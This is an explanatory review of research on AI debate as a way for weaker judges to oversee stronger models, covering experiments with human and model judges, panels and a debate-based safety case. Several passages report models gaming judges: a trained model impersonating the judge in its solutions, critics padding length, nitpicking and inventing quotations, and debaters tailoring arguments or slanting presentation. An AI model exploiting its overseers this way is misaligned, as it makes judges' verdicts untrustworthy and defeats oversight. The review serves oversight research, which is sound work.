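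Khan and colleagues tested this with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. When weaker models judged instead, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive with the best-of-n selection described earlier, having them draft several speeches and using another model to choose the one most likely to convince a judge. The selection was aimed at judges in general rather than at one person. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. In consultancy, however, judges agreed more often with more persuasive consultants and were wrong more often as a result.

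This result is good evidence that optimising for persuasion can favour the truth when someone argues the other side. But the debate software helped the honest side by marking any quotation that matched the hidden text exactly, so debaters could prove what was in the text and couldn't pass off invented passages as genuine.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of problems, including mathematics, coding and logic, using only models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task when the consultant had to argue for an assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped reliably only when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, and results were mixed when the judge could see the whole problem. Much of the benefit in the reading experiments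 may therefore have come from evidence the debaters brought out, rather than from better reasoning by the judge.

### When nobody has to lie

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%, slightly better than the judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies.

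An opponent then has a harder job. Suppose it leads this trusting judge to reject a share s of the adviser's wrong answers, but also a share l of the right ones. The judge becomes more accurate only if

0.25 × s > 0.75 × l

so the opponent has to expose wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it casts doubt on right ones. Kenton and colleagues found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the model they were overseeing was wrong and worse when it was right.

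Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made a similar comparison with human judges. Each of 192 participants answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from an OpenAI chatbot. They knew the chatbot was usually right, and the researchers chose questions so that its first answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants began by reading its arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. They were 73% accurate, against 69% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reading both sides clearly helped on the questions the chatbot got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by always choosing the chatbot's first answer.

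*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved on open consultancy, where there is no critic, in three of the five model pairings tested. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as they did without the critic.

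In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less itself once a critic had spoken, and accepted the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because an objection is most useful to a judge who can check it. The critic's opening speech produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

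### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Most judges in these studies had no strong feelings about the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after questioning either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

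| Judges | Before → after consultancy | Before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4 → 56.0 | 64.2 → 71.1 |
| Sceptical | 59.3 → 64.3 | 62.0 → 69.0 |
| All | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |

Debate made the sceptics, whose general beliefs were wrong, 7 points more accurate, about the same gain as for the mainstream judges. It is much less clear that they needed to hear an opponent, because consultancy also made them 5 points more accurate. The sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not significant.

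Differences between the judges could also explain part of debate's advantage over consultancy. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with more practice.

In the latest large experiment with human judges, each person judged only one debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while with consultancy it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

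The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the contrast with consultancy is less certain. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, which would give the 9-point gap in final accuracy a standard error of nearly 8 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

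Judges can also get a wrong belief from the AI system they are examining. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Doing this research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that judges in real oversight will often know, or be able to guess, which answer the model favours. These judges may then start a debate already leaning towards that answer.

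### What an opponent protects against

The table splits Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges by whether their first answer was right, which shows where debate's advantage came from. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Mainstream judges | Changed their answer after consultancy | Changed their answer after debate |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 42% | 43% |
| First answer right | 36% | 13% |

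Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage was that far fewer judges gave up a right answer.

The consultancy figures mix honest and dishonest consultants. When a consultant who was right disagreed with a mainstream judge, the judge switched to the truth 78% of the time. In debates, where an honest debater always argued for the truth, only 43% of mistaken mainstream judges switched. An opponent therefore seems to help judges keep their initial belief, which is valuable when the belief is true but also means that mistaken judges hear someone defend their mistake.

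This fits the results for the most confident judges in both belief groups combined. Of those who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33% changed it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that an opponent helps to correct firm mistakes. In the earlier results, most people who were sure of a wrong answer switched when an AI adviser argued for the truth unopposed, which is probably too optimistic as a guide to debate.

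An opponent most clearly helps when an adviser misleads by leaving things out. This kind of paltering works only if nobody mentions the rest of the evidence, and an opponent who has the same evidence gains by mentioning it. An opponent helps less if the judge can't tell whose evidence is genuine. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, the true side cited factual sources and the false side cited misinformation, and judges saw these sources only through the debaters.

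### When presentation changes the verdict

A debater can rebut a false statement more easily than a misleading impression. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested whether slanted presentation could win debates. Each of the 369 participants read one debate about a short detective story they hadn't seen. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In most debates, one side slanted its presentation and the other argued normally.

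The slant moved verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This estimate combines debates in which the side accusing the culprit used the slant with an equal number in which the other side did. It therefore shows that presentation can sway a judge whichever side is right, but not whether it helps falsehood more than truth. The two sides never both used a slant in the same debate, although they probably would if training rewarded it.

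The size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers screened the slanted debates before recruiting anyone. They tried each debate on six model judges and kept it only if the slant won over at least one model and pushed none the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Slants that hadn't passed this test might have had less effect on people. On the other hand, the researchers didn't tailor the slants to individual participants, and doing so might have increased the effect.

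Only 30% of participants who read a slanted debate correctly identified the slanted side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no better at finding the culprit, presumably because the slanted side was right about half the time.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues attribute this gap to order, but there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another, so the true side may have spoken first in the easier stories. Swapping the speakers within each story would separate the effect of order from the effect of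 the story.

Across all the study's debates, judges found the culprit only about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. In the debates without any slant, they did so about 51% of the time. This may be the study's most important result for debate, although it is the least noticed. The table compares it with results from the other experiments with human judges.

| Experiment | What debaters could offer the judge | Accuracy for comparison | Accuracy with debate |
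|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations from a hidden text | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden text | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations of reliable and unreliable sources | 63% (first answer) | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments about unfamiliar science | 41% (first answer) | 58% |
| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | Facts from a hidden detective story | Not measured | 52% |

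The questions differ too much for a strict ranking. The detective stories were especially hard, because the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had most often suspected. Still, judges did best when the honest debater had a quotation that nearly settled the matter. In the detective stories, both sides had true facts and disagreed about what they meant.

The judges' explanations are consistent with this. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this difference came from one story about a stolen necklace, in which marks on a carpet revealed the thief. In that story, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others.

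### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Truth could also win because models argue less well for answers they think are wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), before some of them studied human judges. They asked four models for their views on 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four won more often when arguing for their own view than against it.

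The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show that true claims win.

The result may also be due more to the judge than to the debaters. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. Models trained in similar ways may well share moral views, so a debater arguing for its own view may usually have been arguing for the judge's too. This explanation is more plausible because GPT-5, when it compared single arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, preferred the ones they had written against their own views, especially for clarity and relevance.

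When the debaters took turns, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second, the opposite of the pattern in the detective debates.

### Debaters who know their judge

None of the experiments with human judges gave the debaters a profile of the judge. Carro and colleagues recorded what each judge believed before the debate but did not tell the debaters. In some experiments judges could ask questions, so both sides could tailor their arguments somewhat, but nobody compared those debates with ones in which the speeches ignored the judge's questions.

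*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* came close to testing profile tailoring. The researchers described the judge to the debaters as someone likely to disagree with their views, and let one debater choose which side to defend. Models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed likely to hold, but did so much less without the description. However, the researchers told the judge to be objective and never gave it the description. The experiment therefore shows that debaters will try to please a judge whose likely views they know, but it doesn't show whether this makes them more persuasive.

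Training can also adapt debaters to a judge without using a profile of that judge. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters by rewarding them for convincing a weaker judge model. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Only Rahman and colleagues gave debaters a profile that matched their judge, and that judge was simulated. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and asked it to judge as that person. The debaters either knew this profile and could adapt their arguments to it, or knew nothing about the judge. Since both debaters had the same information, a change in accuracy would show which side gained more from it. The simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they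 didn't.

Tailoring did not visibly hurt the true side. If each figure comes from about 448 debates, as the human results do, the 1.2-point difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for falsehood with these judges, but not a small advantage for either side.

The experiment is weak evidence about tailoring to real people, because its simulated judges were poor copies of the participants. After a debate, GPT-4o reached the same verdict as a participant 66.1% of the time when given that participant's profile, and 67.9% of the time without any profile. If the profile didn't help GPT-4o judge as the participant had, the weaknesses a debater exploited in the simulated judge might not have been the participant's. Rahman and colleagues leave the same experiment with human judges to future work.

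## How could debate be protected from arguments tailored to the judge?

A debater can fit an argument to a judge only if it knows something about the judge, so the simplest protection is to withhold the judge's identity, beliefs and past verdicts. This prevents tailoring based on a profile and has almost no downside, but it may not help much. In Rahman and colleagues' study, profiles made no clear difference to simulated judges' verdicts, and in the British political experiments, extra information about listeners added less than half a point to persuasion.

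Tailoring during a conversation is harder to prevent, because judges' questions reveal what they find confusing or doubtful. Banning questions would also hurt the honest debater, who can't correct a misunderstanding without knowing about it, as happened in Irving and Askell's informal trial.

### Drawing judges at random

Developers could also pick the judge at random after the debate ends. In the earlier example, a dishonest debater who could steer the dispute to a point that the judge gets wrong always won. Suppose that different judges get different points wrong, and that at most a tenth of the pool gets any one point wrong. The dishonest debater, who has to choose a point before the judge is picked, then wins at most a tenth of the time. The drawbacks are that the judge can't ask questions during the debate and developers can't choose the best-qualified judge for each subject.

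Most experiments with human judges already had something like this protection, because the debaters knew nothing about their judges. Presentation still swayed people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested longer speeches, jargon, logical fallacies and anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely on what they hear first. Each seemed to move verdicts by 7 to 11 percentage points, though only the combined effect was statistically significant. If tricks like these work on people in general, a debater can use them without knowing who the judge is.

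### Showing one transcript to a panel

If five judges read the same transcript and vote, an argument fitted to one of them still has to win over at least two others. A panel also changes the odds of ordinary mistakes. If each judge is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five judges are right. When p is 60%, the majority is right 68% of the time. When p is 45%, it is right only 41% of the time. Larger panels push these figures further apart, to about 98% and 16% with 101 judges. A panel therefore helps only while its typical member does better than chance.

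Now suppose a fitted argument cuts a judge's chance of being right from 60% to 30% and has no effect on judges it doesn't fit.

| Panel members the argument fits | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 16% |

A single judge would have a 30% chance of reaching the right verdict against the argument. A panel of five does much better if the argument fits only one member, but much worse if it fits all five. A long speech could also include a separate appeal to each member. Five judges take five times as much human time as one.

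Real judges aren't independent, because they share beliefs and habits of thought. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested AI models as judges, gives a formula for how much this matters. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, a panel of K judges reduces random variation only as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.25, five judges are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 4. The best AI judges in the tests shared most of their mistakes. Panels of three drawn from the top five were right 88.8% to 89.6% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

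Carro and colleagues regrouped their human judges into panels. Majority votes were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and the accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 46% to 65%. These were the largest gains in the study, but voting explains only part of them, because individual judges also improved, from about 47% to 61%. Majority voting pushes accuracy further from 50% in either direction, so it lowered the starting figure as well as slightly raising the final one.

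Weighting judges' votes by confidence helps if confident judges are right more often, as they were after these debates. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But consultancy raised judges' confidence without making them more accurate, and a debater might learn to do the same.

Panel members should probably vote before they talk to each other. Among people, accuracy was 63% before they discussed the debate and 62% after. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and members in the majority 8%. When the researchers required these panels to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models. The researchers had also given those judges different personas, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

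*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) raises the possibility that panels of people and AI could do better if the two make different mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. People's accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance. People may also defer to the AI members, much as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong.

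### Models that learn their judges through training

Training can teach a debater what works on its judges even if nobody tells it who they are. Suppose some judges are persuaded by statistics and others by stories about individuals, and the second group tends to ask who was affected. After thousands of verdicts, the debater could learn to answer that question with a story. Withholding profiles wouldn't prevent this, and if judges were drawn at random, the debater would just learn about the whole pool.

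Something similar happened when Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The reward averaged eight votes, but all eight came from the same judge and so had the same weaknesses.

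Adding an opponent helped a lot. The researchers also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge to reject the solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed about as reliable as before, and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also leave less room to explain a subtle error. They think training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to nitpick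 just like critics told to attack, since both received more reward when the judge rejected a solution.

In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Exploiting this judge's weaknesses seems to have been easier to learn than convincing it of the truth.

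Two other projects point the same way. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown can't be relied on to track correctness, which undermines training on such verdicts. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection instead of training, and picked the solutions that a weak AI judge scored highest. On ten programming problems, stronger selection made solutions more convincing but less often correct. Showing the judge a critique removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. (On formal proofs, the rebuttal lowered it.)

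All these judges were AI models that stayed the same throughout, which makes their weaknesses unusually easy to learn. Those of a large and changing pool of people would be harder to learn. But a debater could learn the weaknesses of a model that predicts human verdicts in the same way, if that model decides most of the debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed.

### Checking the evidence and the judges

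Verified quotations, like those in the reading experiments, and fact-checks stop a dishonest debater from inventing evidence to suit a particular judge. They would have caught some of the tricks in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiments, where critics facing a deliberately weakened judge routinely made up quotations from the solution.

Checks do less to stop debaters from using true facts selectively. Arguments for conspiracy theories were less persuasive when they had to be truthful, but they still had an effect. In the detective debates, both sides had to keep to the facts, yet judges did little better than chance. Checks also need a trusted source, which may not exist for new research. If another model does the checking, debaters may learn to fool it too.

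Structured criteria would require judges to answer set questions before giving a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest asking about the evidence, the logic and how well each side answered objections, but they did not test this. They cite research on courtroom judges in which checklists and similar aids made different judges' decisions more alike, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. If judges decide more alike, a debater gains less by tailoring arguments to one of them, but the judges' mistakes also become less independent, which reduces the benefit of using a panel.

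Regular tests on questions with known answers would show developers which judges to rely on and which arguments mislead them. The tests could also teach judges, since Jones and colleagues found that people learned which advisers to distrust only when given the correct answers. A little practice isn't enough, because slanted presentation still swayed participants in the detective experiment after they had judged a practice debate with immediate feedback.

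Tests are also poor at finding rare weaknesses. With 100 test debates, the margin of error on a judge's accuracy is about 10 percentage points either way, so a judge who scores 55% may be worse than chance. A mistake the judge makes on 2 questions in 100 would turn up only about twice, so the tests need debaters that try hard to exploit the judge.

### How a safety case treats human error

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by producing false results. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Developers would train the agent through prover-estimator debate and keep training it while it works. The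 argument depends on human judgments rewarding correct answers reliably enough.

Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on biases or emotions. Mistakes caused by tailoring can be either kind, depending on how developers choose the judges. If one person decides every debate, that person's weakness is systematic, and debaters will tend to learn to exploit it during training. If developers draw judges from a large pool, the same weakness affects few verdicts and acts more like random noise. A weakness that everyone shares is systematic no matter how developers choose the judges.

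The same distinction affects the final check in the sketch, which puts each research paper through several debates and accepts it only if it passes them all. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three is 0.1%. But if it passes because of a mistake that all judges share, three debates are no better than one. Requiring several passes also means rejecting more true papers, since a true paper with an independent 90% chance of passing each debate has only a 73% chance of passing three.

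Buhl and colleagues propose using trial debates as evidence that judges' systematic error is low enough, comparing the judges' decisions with right answers where these exist. They acknowledge that good results in mathematics may not carry over to questions nobody can verify, and that it is hard to say how low the error must be. To reduce it, they suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. Blocking would need careful rules, or a dishonest debater could use it against true claims.

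They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and say the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. They also limit the argument to settings where a few errors can't cause serious harm. In those settings, they assume the worst about each error, because a system that wanted to cause harm could do so exactly where the judges fail.

### Can better design make up for weak judges?

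UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, treats people's biases and limited attention as problems to design around. Experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues give some reason to think this can work. The judge never improved, but a critic with a word limit kept the judge's verdicts useful for much longer. When the researchers weakened the judge, adding a rebuttal made up for part of the loss. The judge in a debate also has to decide only a small part of a question, and developers can choose which kinds of small question to leave to people.

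The opposing view is that judges' weaknesses limit what debate can do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that on research tasks that are hard to supervise, "human approval does not indicate correctness", though it still lists better oversight as one of the remaining options. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. They also cite research in which debate did better than other oversight methods at a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger.

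The evidence is consistent with a limit on how well debate can be protected, which good design can raise. How much it can be raised depends on whether developers find the weaknesses that judges share before the debaters do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues could see their model exploiting the judge because they had the right answers to compare with the judge's verdicts. Developers won't have those answers for the questions on which people most need debate.
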